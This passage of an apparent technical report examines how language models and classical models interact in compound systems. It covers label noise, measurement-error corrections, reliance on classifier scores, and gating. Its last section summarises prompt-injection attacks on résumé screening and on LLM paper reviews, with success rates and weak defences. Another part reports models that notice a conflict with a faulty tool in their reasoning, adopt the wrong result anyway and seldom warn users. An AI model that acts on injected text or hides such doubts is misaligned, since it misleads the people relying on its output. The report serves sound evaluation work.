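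Murin recommends fixing the model version and repeating the comparison before any substitution. That works only while the supplier keeps offering the version. In *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON*, Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024) treat the retirement of models as a central problem for research that relies on model-generated labels, and they look for replacements among open models, whose weights a user can download and keep. In the nine text classification tasks they studied, wherever a closed model did best, the performance of at least one open model was not detectably different.

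Models with similar performance can still make different errors. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared models' answers to the 12,032 multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Pro, a standard test. Models that each got more than 60% right gave different answers on 16% to 38% of the questions. A hospital that switches to an equally accurate backup should therefore retrain its ensemble.

### Training on a language model's labels

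When a language model labels the training data, as in TikTok's video moderation, its errors become part of the target the classical model learns to reproduce. The classical model can't learn to discount those errors because its training data includes no more reliable labels.

Random errors in a language model's labels mainly distort the probabilities that a classical model learns from them. Suppose a language model labels past readmissions as avoidable or not, and flips one label in ten at random. A classical model trained on many such labels will predict a risk of 0.14 for patients whose true risk is 0.05 (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1), and 0.74 for those whose true risk is 0.80, but it will still rank the patients correctly. Systematic errors can change the ranking as well. If the language model labels every readmission of a dialysis patient as unavoidable, the classical model will learn to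 rank dialysis patients lowest.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared the two kinds of error. They fine-tuned Laya, a small network that chooses among listed options, such as which department should handle a support ticket. A language model had written its 2,818 training examples along with the labels. Khan and Misri then replaced some labels with wrong ones:

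| Labels replaced | Change in accuracy (from 86.9%) |
|---|---|
| 10%, at random | −0.2 points (not detectable) |
| 20%, at random | −3.4 points |
| 40%, at random | −8.7 points |
| 20%, with the option most easily confused with the right one | −7.4 points |

Plausible mistakes thus reduced accuracy about twice as much as random ones at the same rate. Each noisy result comes from a single run, but four runs with the original labels were within 0.1 points of each other, so the gap is probably not due to chance. In every noisy run, the network's average confidence also fell below its accuracy, roughly as the arithmetic above suggests.

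The same language model wrote the test labels, so any mistake it made consistently would count as correct. A model from another family disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels. In about half of the disagreements over a choice among named options, it picked the easily confused option, which suggests that real labelling errors are more like the harmful kind.

*Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) directly measures how often a small model's errors coincide with those of the language model that labelled its training data. Both models had to find named entities, such as people and organisations, in the same test texts. For 79% of the entities that the small model missed, the language model had also made an error at that place. The figure was 81% for entities that the small model marked only in part, 63% for entities that it invented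 and 55% for those that it put in the wrong class.

Some of this overlap may come from passages that would be difficult for any model. But inherited omissions are hard to catch, because a reviewer who checks only the entities that a system found won't see the ones it missed.

### Why a measured difference shrinks

For estimation, the hospital instead wants to know how much more often patients without help return than patients with help. In the running example, the true gap is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40, but the hospital can only compare patients the extractor flagged with those it did not.

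Call the two true return rates p₁ (without help) and p₀ (with help). Suppose the extractor's errors are unrelated to the outcome, so that among patients in the same true situation, those who will return are no more likely to get a wrong value than the others. Precision is the share of flagged patients who really lack help. The *negative predictive value* (NPV) is the share of unflagged patients who really have it. Each group is a mixture of the two kinds of patient:

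return rate if flagged = precision × p₁ + (1 − precision) × p₀

return rate if not flagged = (1 − NPV) × p₁ + NPV × p₀

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

measured gap = (precision + NPV − 1) × (p₁ − p₀)

Here the precision is 90 ÷ 180 = 0.50 and the NPV is 810 ÷ 820 = 0.988, so the multiplier is 0.488 and the measured gap is about 0.195. The hospital measures less than half of the real difference, so it might decide against paying for carers. Collecting data on more patients wouldn't help, because the estimate would converge on the wrong number. The underestimate is worst for rare conditions. If only 2% of patients lacked help, the same extractor's precision would drop to about 16% and the hospital would measure about 15% of the gap.

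### Errors that depend on the outcome

The multiplier can shrink a difference, but it can't create one from nothing. *Differential error*, whose rate depends on the outcome, can do that.

Take a field that has no connection with readmission, such as whether the patient keeps a pet. Let 10% of patients keep one and let 20% of all patients return, whether or not they have a pet. The extractor finds 90% of the pets. But sicker patients have longer notes, and a longer note gives it more chances to mistake a therapy dog or a daughter's cat for the patient's own pet. So it wrongly flags 20% of the petless patients who will return, and 7.5% of the petless patients who won't. For 1,000 patients:

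| | Return (200) | Do not return (800) |
|---|---|---|
| Have a pet, flagged | 18 | 72 |
| Have no pet, flagged | 36 | 54 |
| Not flagged | 146 | 674 |

Of the 180 flagged patients, 54 (30%) return, compared with 146 (17.8%) of the 820 others. The hospital measures a gap of about 12 percentage points, but the true gap is zero.

The component test doesn't reveal this problem. The extractor wrongly flags 90 of the 900 patients without a pet. Its specificity and sensitivity are both 90% and its precision is 50%, the same as for "no help at home". Yet the hospital measures half of a real difference for "no help at home" and a difference that doesn't exist for pets. To tell the two cases apart, a tester would have to measure the error rates separately for patients who returned and patients who didn't.

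An ensemble will rank patients better with the faulty pet field than without it, because the field picks out patients with long notes, who tend to be sicker. This advantage ends when the hospital introduces a shorter note template.

Yang and Wang consider the case in which the language model measures the outcome of a regression instead of one of its inputs. Ordinary linear regression then gives unbiased estimates only if the labelling errors average zero for every combination of the explanatory variables. They illustrate this with a simulated drug trial of 10,000 patients, in which an annotator reads the notes for side effects. The drug's true effect is 1.0 on the scale that logistic regression uses.

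| Annotator | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects among treated patients, 1% among the others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% among treated patients, 30% among the others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator gives the estimate closest to the truth. Of the two more accurate annotators, one makes the drug look much safer than it is, and the other makes it look more dangerous. A hospital choosing by accuracy alone would have picked the third annotator. Yang and Wang designed the errors to illustrate this problem, so the simulation shows that it can happen but not how often.

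### How often real conclusions change

Yang and Wang also reanalysed two published studies with eight language models in place of the human annotators. One was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 American schoolchildren, in which the effect was 0.44 when people scored the children's essays. With language models as scorers, the effect was smaller in all eight cases, ranging from 0.19 to 0.35. The estimate closest to the human one came from a model whose scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the human scores, not from the model with the highest correlation (0.73).

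The other study tested whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more often than it connects them with bad news. Labels from crowdsourced workers indicated that it does, by about 0.24, but labels from two of the eight models reversed the sign. This case is weaker evidence about highly accurate models, because the annotators, human and machine, disagreed with one another on 29% to 66% of the items. With that much disagreement, it isn't clear that they were measuring the same thing.

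A much larger study, *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), gives some idea of how often a language model's labels lead to wrong conclusions. It used 18 models to produce 13 million labels for 37 labelling tasks from published social science. It then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label is more common in one group of texts than in another, such as whether Conservative manifestos take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour ones. It counted a conclusion as wrong if the language model's labels led to a different result from the human labels, either on whether there was a statistically significant difference or on its direction.

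With equal weight given to hypotheses with and without a difference, the best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time. The smallest models did so about 50% of the time, hardly better than random labels at 53%.

Both kinds of bias appear to be present. GPT-4o missed 32% of the differences that existed, as expected from shrinkage. It also found a difference in 26% of the cases where human labels showed none. Random labels produced a difference in only 8% of those cases, so errors unrelated to the groups probably don't explain most of the false findings.

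High accuracy lowered the risk of wrong conclusions but did not remove it. On one task, a model and prompt with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 93% still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Many errors concerned hypotheses near the threshold of significance, where changing a few labels can change the result. The models tested were from the GPT-4o generation, and stronger ones did better, so current models probably make fewer such errors. But the gains were slowing. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowered the risk for Llama models by only 5 percentage points.

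Baumann and colleagues also checked whether a dishonest researcher could get a false result by choosing among the 18 models and a handful of prompts. For 94% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. A team that tries several extractors and keeps the one with the most interesting result could make the same error unintentionally.

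### Repairs that use human labels

Two well-known repairs, *prediction-powered inference* and *design-based supervised learning*, combine a language model's labels for everyone with human labels for a random sample. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, write their common idea as one formula. For patient i, let gᵢ be the predicted value and Yᵢ the true one. Let πᵢ be the probability that a person checks this patient's notes, and let Sᵢ be 1 if that happens and 0 if it doesn't. The analysis then uses:

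Ỹᵢ = gᵢ + (Sᵢ ÷ πᵢ) × (Yᵢ − gᵢ)

Suppose the hospital wants to know how many of its 1,000 patients have no help at home. The extractor flags 180. A nurse checks 200 randomly chosen notes, so π is 0.2 and each error she finds counts five times. On average, she finds 18 false flags and 2 missed patients. The false flags take 18 × 5 = 90 off the total and the missed patients add 2 × 5 = 10. The corrected total is 180 − 90 + 10 = 100, which is the true number.

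The correction works however bad the extractor is, because Sᵢ ÷ πᵢ averages 1 over repeated random samples, so gᵢ cancels out on average and leaves Yᵢ. To study how the lack of help varies with age, the hospital would run its regression on Ỹ instead of the extractor's output. When the field is an input to the regression, as in the readmission gap, the hospital would apply the same correction to each patient's term in the equations that the regression solves.

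The two methods differ mainly in their choice of g. In its simplest form, prediction-powered inference uses the language model's output as g. Design-based supervised learning instead trains a model on the checked notes to predict the true value from the language model's output and other data, and each note's prediction comes from a model that was not trained on that note. A more accurate g leaves smaller errors to correct, which makes the estimate more precise.

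Neither method assumes anything about the language model's errors, but both assume that the human labels are correct, that the hospital knows each note's probability of selection, and that this probability is never zero. If nurses check only the notes that look odd to them, the guarantee no longer holds.

Correcting for a language model's labeling errors makes estimates noisier. When Baumann and colleagues tried design-based supervised learning and a related method, false findings fell sharply, to about the intended 5% in the best case. But missed differences rose by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and language model labels. On average, using 1,000 human labels alone gave the fewest wrong conclusions, about 20%. That comparison somewhat favors human labels, since 1,000 texts could be as much as 70% of a dataset.

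Wang and Li had better results with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. They kept each model's probabilities for all categories instead of only its top choice, then corrected the estimates with design-based supervised learning. In all nine combinations of three models and three datasets, the corrected estimates had 8% to 21% less error than estimates from the same number of human labels alone. Keeping the probabilities lowered the error in all nine cases with the correction, but in only five without it.

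The results also show that correction may not be worthwhile when the bias is small. On two of the three datasets, the uncorrected estimates usually had less total error than the corrected ones, because the bias was smaller than the noise that the correction added. But a researcher needs some human labels for comparison to know that the bias is small.

### A repair without human labels

These methods need a labelled sample in every application, as *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) notes. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) replaces that sample with at least three imperfect labels for each item, for example from three different language models.

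The method first uses the pattern of agreement among the three models to estimate how often each one is wrong. Three yes-or-no labels can form eight patterns, and the frequencies of those patterns give seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the share of true cases, and each model's true positive rate and false positive rate. The frequencies therefore determine the unknowns if the models make their errors independently and at least one model is known to label true cases "yes" more often than false ones.

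Next, the method rescales each label:

M = (label − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

For the hospital's extractor, a flag becomes (1 − 0.1) ÷ 0.8 = 1.125 and no flag becomes −0.125. Patients without help then average 1 and patients with help average 0, as they would with perfect labels. Finally, the method combines the three rescaled labels as M₁M₂ + M₁M₃ + M₂M₃ − 2M₁M₂M₃ and uses the result in the regression. With this formula, small mistakes in the estimated error rates largely cancel.

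The method depends on the models' errors being independent. Egami and Shin relax this assumption by letting error rates vary with measured features of the text, such as its length or topic, so the models may all do worse on long notes. But if all three models misread the same abbreviation for a reason these features don't capture, their agreement will still be counted as evidence that they are right. With three yes-or-no labels, the data can't reveal this problem because the statistical model fits them perfectly. A fourth label makes some checks possible, but passing them doesn't prove that the errors are independent.

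In a simulation based on 12,973 political advertisements, where the errors were independent by design, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 94.8% of the time. Intervals based on a majority vote of the same three labels contained it 1.8% of the time. A harder test used 1,412 real complaints about Chinese officials, where independent errors were not guaranteed. The method's intervals contained the benchmark value 86% of the time, compared with 15% to 57% for intervals based on a single language model and 98% for design-based supervised learning with 500 expert labels. The method was much better than no correction, but its intervals in this test were too narrow, possibly because the models shared some errors. If a few human labels are available, Egami and Shin recommend combining the method with design-based supervised learning, which removes the need to assume independence.

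### Why the repairs do not fix single decisions

All of these methods correct averages over many patients. In the nurse's check, a patient with a false flag gets a value of 1 + 5 × (0 − 1) = −4, and a missed patient gets 5. These values correct the total, but they don't describe any patient's situation at home. The extractor's fields stay the same for the 800 patients whose notes nobody checked. The hospital knows that about half the flags are wrong, but not which ones.

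The hospital also should not put the corrected gap back into its ensemble. The true difference of 0.40 is the right figure for deciding whether carers are worth the money, but an ensemble that applied it to the extractor's flags would score flagged patients at 0.50 when 30% of them return. This is the same mistake as training a model on checked fields and then running it on unchecked ones.

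## What happens when a classical model's output feeds a language model?

A logistic regression gives each input a weight that is the same for every patient. A tree ensemble is more complicated, but it also follows fixed rules. A language model has no such rule for a score in its prompt. When the hospital's second language model receives "readmission risk: 0.30", the score's influence on the advice depends on the instructions, the surrounding text and the version of the model. The model may follow the score, ignore it, or write plausible reasons for a wrong score.

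### A random forest's score in a credit prompt

Datta and Prahallad (2026), in *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, tried to predict which credit card clients would default. Their dataset has 23 columns, such as credit limit, age and repayment history, for 30,000 clients, 22.1% of whom defaulted. They trained a random forest, a tree ensemble, on 24,000 clients. The prompt for the language model, Claude Sonnet 5, contained only 12 labelled examples, half of them defaulters. For each new client, the language model gave a yes-or-no prediction and a probability.

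They then combined the two by adding the forest's probability and decision to the prompt, along with the eight columns that mattered most to the forest. The results are for the same 2,000 held-out clients:

| | Recall | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.373 | 0.479 | 0.790 |
| Language model, all columns | 0.473 | 0.498 | 0.719 |
| Language model, eight columns | 0.543 | 0.529 | 0.723 |
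| Eight columns and the forest's output | 0.491 | 0.524 | 0.782 |
| Eight columns and three classifiers' outputs | 0.446 | 0.510 | 0.776 |

Giving the language model the random forest's output raised its AUROC from 0.72 to 0.78, and its recall was then 0.118 higher than the forest's. Adding the outputs of a logistic regression and another tree ensemble didn't improve the ranking and lowered recall, probably because all three classifiers made similar predictions. Telling the language model to "act as a trained Random Forest" made no detectable difference.

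The combined system ranked clients slightly worse than the forest alone, so there is no sign that the language model added any ranking ability. The system caught about 217 of the 442 defaulters, compared with the forest's 165, but it also raised more false alarms, flagging about 386 clients compared with the forest's 247. Lowering the forest's threshold would have a similar effect. In a separate test on all 6,000 held-out clients, Datta and Prahallad gave defaulters more weight when training the forest, which raised its F1 from 0.458 to 0.538, above the combined system's 0.524.

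They also tried the opposite direction, giving a random forest the language model's prediction and confidence as two extra columns. AUROC changed by −0.002 and recall by +0.002, neither distinguishable from zero, even though the language model's confidence ranked as the forest's most important input. This is probably because the language model had based its prediction on columns the forest already had.

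This null result is little evidence about the hospital, where the first language model reads notes that the ensemble can't, because the study included no such text. It also used one dataset, one language model and one draw of the 12 examples for each condition, so a different draw might change the smaller differences. Another way of connecting the two models may work better even on tables. *Transformers Boost the Performance of Decision Trees on Tabular Data* (2025) starts a boosted ensemble from the language model's scores, so that the trees learn to correct them, and reports better predictions.

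### How often language models follow a classifier

An AUROC so close to the forest's suggests that Claude Sonnet 5 mostly followed the score. *Small Models are Valuable Plug-ins for Large Language Models* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured this directly by putting a small text classifier's label and confidence into GPT-3.5's prompt. GPT-3.5 changed the label in about 0.2% of cases on two tasks. On a third task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, it changed the label in 12.5% of cases, and about 65% of those changes were right.

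Accuracy on that task rose from 83.1% for the classifier alone to 86.0%. Most of the gain depended on the prompt including both the classifier's confidence and 32 examples that showed its predictions beside the correct labels. Without the confidence figures, accuracy was 83.1%, and without the examples it was 83.6%. Confidence figures seem more useful to a language model when the prompt also shows how reliable the classifier has been.

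Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, let language models call a classifier as a tool. The classifier was a graph neural network that sorted research papers into 40 subjects, partly by the citations linking them. The final answers of Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, matched the classifier's in 97.6% to 99.2% of cases. The model could also request a score meant to indicate when the classifier was likely to be wrong, but in 83% of cases it made only one call, read the label and stopped.

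Following the classifier was usually sensible, because it was much more accurate than the language model alone. Two other small models, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B, agreed with it only 53% and 60% of the time and did worse as a result, getting 32% and 36% of the papers right, compared with 49% for the classifier alone. So a language model that often overrides a classifier isn't necessarily exercising good judgement.

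Knowing which outputs to override is difficult. Wang and Vemuri tried to choose between the classifier and two alternatives, using signals such as the classifier's confidence. Their best methods achieved at most a third of the gain possible with perfect choices. The prompt told the language models to consult the tool before answering, and all the models tested had 7 billion parameters or fewer, so larger models may behave differently.

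A classical component, such as a search component, can also output a passage of text. A single instruction can then determine how much the language model relies on that passage. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that was instructed to answer only from the retrieved passages. When the passages were true but off-topic, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs, although it had answered 83.7% of the questions correctly without passages. The prompt without passages had to use a different instruction, so the two conditions don't match exactly. Ordinary retrieval also lowered accuracy, by about six points, because it sometimes missed the relevant passage.

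A better retriever may not improve a language model's answers. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a system that answers medical questions for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. A new retriever raised the precision of its search results from 0.270 to 0.396, but the answers did not improve. The study attributes this mainly to the way the small language model responded, which did not change when it was given better passages.

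### How a number changes the decision

Adding a probability to a prompt can change a language model's decisions even when the number contains no new information. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including two settings of GPT-5, simplified medical cases from four areas. For each case, the model could diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision. They also asked each model how likely the disease was, then calculated which penalties for the possible outcomes would best explain its choices.

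If p is the probability of disease, a consistent decision-maker compares three expected costs:

ruling out = p × cost of a missed case

diagnosing = (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

deferring = a fixed cost

Suppose the penalty is 5 for a missed case, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for deferring. When p is 0.30, the expected penalty is 1.5 for not diagnosing, 0.7 for diagnosing and 0.5 for deferring, so deferring is best. If the penalty for deferring were 0.8 instead, diagnosing would be best.

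Putting a probability in the prompt made the models defer less often, as if the penalty for deferring had risen. This happened even when the probability was the same model's own estimate from a separate conversation. In the hospital, adding a well-calibrated risk score could therefore make the second language model refer fewer patients to a doctor, even where it would have estimated the same risk by itself.

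Including the true probability in the prompt made the models more consistent. GPT-5 at its higher reasoning setting matched its own implied costs in 99% of cases with the probability, up from 75% without it. Stating the desired costs in the prompt usually moved the implied costs in the right direction, but in 12.5% of settings it moved this version of GPT-5 the wrong way. When asked about their costs, the models gave answers that predicted only 24% to 58% of their decisions.

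The size of the classical model's score may also affect the language model's judgement. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) cites evidence that several models show *anchoring*, where a number in the prompt pulls the model's own estimate towards it. An inflated score, such as 0.75 when the true risk is 0.25, could therefore distort a language model's judgement even if the model doesn't accept the score outright.

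The label on a score can also affect how much weight a language model gives it. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, showed language models ten past predictions from a "human expert" and ten from an "algorithm". One source was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the model had to bet on one of them. Models from 2024 favoured the algorithm, often even when it was the weaker source, although they rated human experts higher when asked directly about trust. When the researchers repeated the tests in January 2026, newer models, including GPT-5, chose the better source more reliably, but their direct trust ratings favoured algorithms more often than before. A model update could therefore change how much weight a score gets, even if the score and the prompt stay the same.

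### When the output is wrong

Language models have long had trouble rejecting wrong outputs from tools. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models arithmetic problems and a broken calculator's output. The models often copied the wrong answer and invented a justification for it. A short warning that the tool could be wrong helped a great deal, raising GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when it reasoned step by step.

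The same study tested a real learned component, an object detector for a simulated household robot. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro looked at 214 images with the detector's labels and decided whether to accept the labels. Their best F1 score was 69%. Adding the detector's confidence scores to the prompt lowered F1 slightly in all four comparisons.

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with 14 models and three tools. They took each tool's real output and replaced the part containing the answer with plausible but wrong content. The *adoption rate* is the share of cases in which the wrong content appeared in the model's final answer. Because a model may have little choice but to trust a search result about recent facts, they also report an *override rate*, which counts only the items that the model had answered correctly without the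 tool.

| Tool | Task | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Factual questions | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second language model | Summarising documents | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | Arithmetic | 35.5% | 33.5% |

For example, all 14 models correctly answered that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after receiving altered search results. Models accepted even an obviously unrelated answer, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, in 12.6% of searches. On a set of 90 questions, the stronger models GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the wrong search answer 49% to 59% of the time.

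Only web search resembles a classical component, since search engines usually rank pages with learned models, but the researchers altered the text of the pages, not the ranking. The second language model isn't classical, and the code executor doesn't use a learned model. None of the tools returned a risk score, so the 68% figure doesn't estimate how often the hospital's second language model would repeat a wrong score.

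A model can notice a conflict in its reasoning, adopt the wrong result anyway and not warn the user, and this could happen in mixed systems too. On the arithmetic task, two Qwen models noted a conflict in their reasoning in 88% and 96% of the cases where they adopted the wrong result. Their reasoning contained the correct value in 73% and 64% of those cases. Across the search and arithmetic tasks, only 4.2% of the final answers with wrong content included a warning to the user, and most of those warnings came from one model. A nurse who sees only the final advice would usually not learn that the model had questioned the score in its reasoning.

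How the output reaches the model can also matter. Six models adopted wrong arithmetic results 40.2% of the time when the results came from a tool call, but only 1.8% of the time when the user supplied them. The difference was small for search results. The comparison is imperfect because the models had access to a tool in only one condition, but it is a reason to test the hospital's language model with scores delivered exactly as they will be in use.

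Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce adoption. These are the averages for six models using web search:

| Change | Wrong results adopted | Accuracy with correct results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 94.2% |
| Instruction to compare results with prior knowledge | 67.6% | 90.9% |
| Instruction to verify conflicts with more tool calls | 70.0% | 94.2% |
| Instruction to report conflicts | 72.0% | 93.3% |
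| Source label, such as Wikipedia or Reddit | 71.1–72.4% | not reported |
| Reliability label of 0.10 | 71.5% | not reported |
| Reliability label of 0.95 | 73.7% | not reported |
| Reliability label "Low" | 70.3% | not reported |
| Reliability label "High" | 74.9% | not reported |

The instruction to verify offered the best balance. It also lowered adoption with the code executor from 40.2% to 30.4%, and barely reduced accuracy when results were correct. The reliability labels, the closest equivalent to a classifier's confidence, had little effect. Models adopted results labelled 0.10 almost as often as those labelled 0.95, despite an instruction in the prompt to consider the labels. The words "Low" and "High" made a slightly larger difference. Unlike these labels, the confidence figures that helped GPT-3.5 came with examples of the classifier's past successes and mistakes.

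Further training did not solve the problem. The most successful method trained models to prefer responses that resisted wrong results. In the model where it worked best, it lowered adoption of wrong results by 4.7 percentage points but also lowered accuracy with correct results by 1.7 points. Rewarding correct answers increased adoption of wrong results in two of three models. Training on examples that included successful resistance raised adoption from 68.8% to 78.6% in one model, GPT-OSS-20B.

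The researchers also examined three models' internal activations after the code executor had returned a result. A simple classifier could use these activations to distinguish correct from corrupted results almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.993. So the activations contained information about the errors that the models' answers often failed to reflect. Adjusting the activations in the direction associated with corrupted results generally made the models adopt such results less often, but it clearly improved accuracy in only one of the three. Strong adjustments made all three less accurate even when the tool was right.

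### A classifier as a gate

A classical model used as a gate changes the mix of cases that a language model judges. Suppose a video platform uses a language model to review uploads. The model flags 90% of the videos that break a rule and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't. At first it reviews every upload, and 10% of them break the rule. Then the platform adds a small classifier that removes the obvious violations first, so only 2% of the videos reaching the language model break the rule.

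| For every 1,000 videos reviewed | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Break the rule | 100 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 90 | 18 |
| Wrongly flagged | 45 | 49 |
| Precision | 67% (90 of 135) | 27% (18 of 67) |

The language model and its error rates are unchanged, but most of its flags are now wrong because there are far fewer violations to find and slightly more harmless videos to flag by mistake. A component test on ordinary uploads would still give a precision of 67%.

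The error rates may also get worse, because the gate has removed the easiest cases. If sensitivity fell to 70% and the false positive rate rose to 10%, only one flag in eight would be correct. Wang and Vemuri's results suggest that cases which are hard for a classifier can be hard for a language model too. On papers whose neighbours in the citation network mostly shared their subject, the classifier's accuracy was 71%, and that of Qwen2.5 7B, given only the text, was 42%. On papers whose neighbours mostly had other subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 30% and Qwen's was 16%.

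The hospital's gate instead raises the base rate, because it passes on the patients with high scores. At the threshold of 0.30, 36% of the patients who reach the second language model will return, compared with 15% of all patients. That would raise the precision of any further check, though 60 of the 150 returning patients never reach the model. People can also exploit a gate if they can work out which cases avoid review.

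To measure the video reviewer's precision in use, the platform has to test it on videos that the gate sends it. This requires more labelling, because a test set with 100 violations takes about 5,000 of these videos, compared with about 1,000 ordinary uploads. If the platform later changes the gate's threshold, the mix of videos will change again and the measured precision may no longer apply.

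## How do manipulated inputs pass from one component to the next?

People who want to manipulate a compound system can usually reach only its first component. A job applicant controls the wording of a résumé but has no access to the model that ranks applicants. The applicant's changes can reach that model only through the interfaces between components, and a tiny change to a document can greatly change the numbers that the next component receives.

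### A small edit that flips a field

In the simplest version of the hospital's ensemble, patients flagged as having no help at home score 0.30 and everyone else scores about 0.10. The extractor sets this flag to either 0 or 1, and the trees split it at 0.5. An engineer might test the ensemble's robustness by nudging its inputs, and prove that no change smaller than 0.5 alters any score. The proof is correct, but it covers only changes that never occur, because the extractor never outputs a value between 0 and 1. Adding a sentence to the note can change the flag from 0 to 1, which roughly triples the score.

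Security researchers distinguish changes in the *problem space*, the real document or program, from changes in the *feature space*, the numbers that a classifier receives. As *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) explains, you generally can't work directly backwards from a change in the numbers to a real object that would produce it. A test of the downstream classifier alone may therefore fail it because of numbers that no real document could produce, or pass it even though it breaks when somebody edits the text.

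Malware detectors have had this problem. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) found that defences designed around changes to a detector's numerical inputs could fail against altered malware that still worked. The defences held up against several kinds of real attack once they accounted for *conserved features*, which an attacker can't change without breaking the malware. The number of past admissions is a similar feature for the hospital, provided it comes from the hospital's own database and not from the notes.

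Yes-or-no fields do allow a more useful proof. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026), a language model fills in a list of yes-or-no features for each text, and a logistic regression classifies the text from them. Each feature has a fixed weight, so an engineer can work out exactly which flips would change a decision. Suppose a text has log-odds of −1.0 (a probability of 27%), the threshold is 50%, and three features now at 0 have weights of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. No single flip reaches the threshold, but flipping the first two raises the log-odds to 0.1, or 52%. To guarantee the whole system's decision, the engineer would also have to show that an edit to the text can flip only one feature, which is difficult when a single prompt fills in the whole list.

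### Sensitivity multiplies along a chain

For components that pass numbers to each other, there is a simple rule. A function f has a *Lipschitz bound* K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K × |x − y|

If f feeds a second function g, their bounds multiply:

|g(f(x)) − g(f(y))| ≤ K(g) × |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K(g) × K(f) × |x − y|

For example, multiplying bounds of 3 and 2 gives the chain a bound of 6, so a change of 0.01 in the input moves the final output by at most 0.06. The rule never underestimates the largest possible change, but it can overestimate it, because the worst cases of the two components may never coincide. A chain of 20 components with a bound of 2 each gets a combined bound of over a million. If any component has no finite bound, the rule gives none for the chain. This rules out chains that include a tree ensemble, because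 its score jumps at each cut-off, however small the change that crosses it.

The rule also needs a sensible measure of the size of a change, which is hard to find for text. Deleting "no" from "no help at home" changes one word but reverses the meaning. If we count edited words, every extractor of a 0-or-1 field has a bound of 1, because two different notes differ by at least one word and their fields differ by at most 1. The bound is therefore the same for an accurate extractor as for one that fills in the field according to whether the note has an even number of letters.

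Inside a language model, words become lists of numbers, so a small change is easier to define. But standard self-attention, which relates each word to the others, has no global Lipschitz bound, meaning no fixed limit on how much it can amplify a change in its input. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) modified the transformer to have such a bound and enforced it throughout training. Their model was tiny by current standards, at 145 million parameters. With a bound below 10, it correctly predicted the next token of internet text 21% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. It needed a bound of 10²⁶⁴ to match the ordinary model.

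That number is a worst-case bound, and the model may be much less sensitive in practice. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal activation was 160, very far from the worst case, compared with 148,480 for the ordinary model. Tighter bounds can also be useful in small networks. Newhouse and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same 45% accuracy and bounds of 15.2 and about 7,600, and the one with the lower bound remained more accurate when they altered the images. Models that write text present another obstacle, however, because they usually have to pick a word. If the probability of "yes" slips from 0.51 to 0.49, a model that always picks the likelier answer changes the field completely.

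### How often altered documents change the result

Since proofs are mostly unavailable, the evidence about language models comes from testing them on altered documents. Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, built a test of résumé screening from 1,000 LinkedIn profiles and 1,000 job advertisements. Language models rated each applicant as no match, a potential match or a strong match. Some types of manipulation raised the rating more than 80% of the time.

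The defences helped only a little. Protective instructions in the prompt reduced attacks by 10.1% and increased false rejections by 12.5%. Extra training to recognise text that doesn't belong in a résumé reduced attacks by 15.4% and increased false rejections by 10.4%. Using both reduced attacks by 26.3%. If that reduction applied equally to every type of attack, one that worked 80% of the time without defences would still work more than half the time.

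A high success rate can also reflect a lenient model. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025), which used 1,000 machine-written reviews of conference papers, manipulation raised acceptance to as much as 100%. But many of the models recommended acceptance for more than 95% of papers even without manipulation, so it could barely raise their acceptance rates. A small average change can also make a system look more resistant than it is. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), the review system with the smallest average change in score under manipulation had changes that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.85 in its own scores. Another system seemed resistant, probably because it gave nearly every paper a score between 4 and 6.

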